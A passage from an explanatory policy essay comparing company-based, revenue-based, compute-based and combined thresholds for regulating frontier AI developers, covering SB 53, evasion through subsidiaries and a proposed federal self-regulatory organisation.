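Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach could cover too little if dangerous capabilities spread to companies behind the frontier. They expect the largest developers would still need special rules, but admit they have no very good answer for everyone else. Strict limits on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international agreement, so they put more weight on protecting critical infrastructure against misuse. The lack of a good answer for everyone else is a serious gap, because B,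 C and D are all examples of capabilities spreading.

They are more confident about companies that split their spending between subsidiaries to stay under $1 billion. Banking and labour law already have tests for treating connected companies as one, and so few companies are at the frontier that an attempt to evade the rule would probably be obvious. That seems right for subsidiaries, but it wouldn't help with C, where the two companies really are independent.

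Company-based rules also leave some questions of degree. Someone must still decide whether an update is a "major decision" or a capability gain is "substantial", much as developers now decide under SB 53 whether a model is "substantially modified". Ball and Ramakrishnan would reply that this is at least a question about risk, not about the meaning of "model". The regular disclosures would also help, because a company that misjudged one update would have to report that update's effects a few months later.

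### Revenue tests and combined rules

California and New York already use a company-based test, the $500 million revenue threshold, but only in addition to a compute threshold. The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI start-ups, supports revenue tests. Its *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-Based Thresholds* argues that thresholds based on compute or training cost are unlikely to protect small companies.

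Rules based on revenue and rules based on AI spending can treat the same company differently. A start-up with $100 million in revenue might raise enough money to spend $1 billion on AI research. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text would cover it, but California would require only a basic report that needn't discuss catastrophic risk. A retailer with $10 billion in revenue that trained a single frontier model for $100 million would fall outside the sample text, but California would require more than the basic report. AI spending better indicates which companies might build something dangerous, while revenue is easier to check and better indicates which can afford compliance staff.

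Out of Control points out that about 9,100 American companies had sales above $500 million in 2024, and most of them have little to do with building AI. It also warns that fixed thresholds encourage companies to stay just below them, as France's 50-employee threshold does. A large company could pay a smaller, exempt one to do the regulated work. In C, for instance, a bank might hire an independent laboratory with little revenue to train the model further, and the laboratory could then release it with only the basic report.

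Defenders of compute thresholds still think they are the best way to keep the burden of regulation small, as Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argued after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Hobbyists and hospital suppliers can tell at once that they are far below 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan see some merit in a combined rule, under which training one model above 10^26 operations would bring all of a company's risky activities under the law. This rule would cover the developer in A and the company in C, as well as a student model like D if either of them trained it. B would still depend on what the original developer had done before release.

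A proposal for the US federal government would go further towards regulating companies. Lawfare reports that the executive branch is considering a self-regulatory organisation for AI, whose rules would legally bind all frontier developers. A government agency would supervise it, and developers could appeal its decisions to that agency and then to a federal court. The Cato Institute says that an existing precedent, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, moves at the pace of the securities industry. Such a body could revise its rules on updates much faster than a legislature, but critics fear that the largest developers would control it. Those developers would then have a say in how much a smaller competitor, like the company in C, had to do before releasing a model built on one of theirs.
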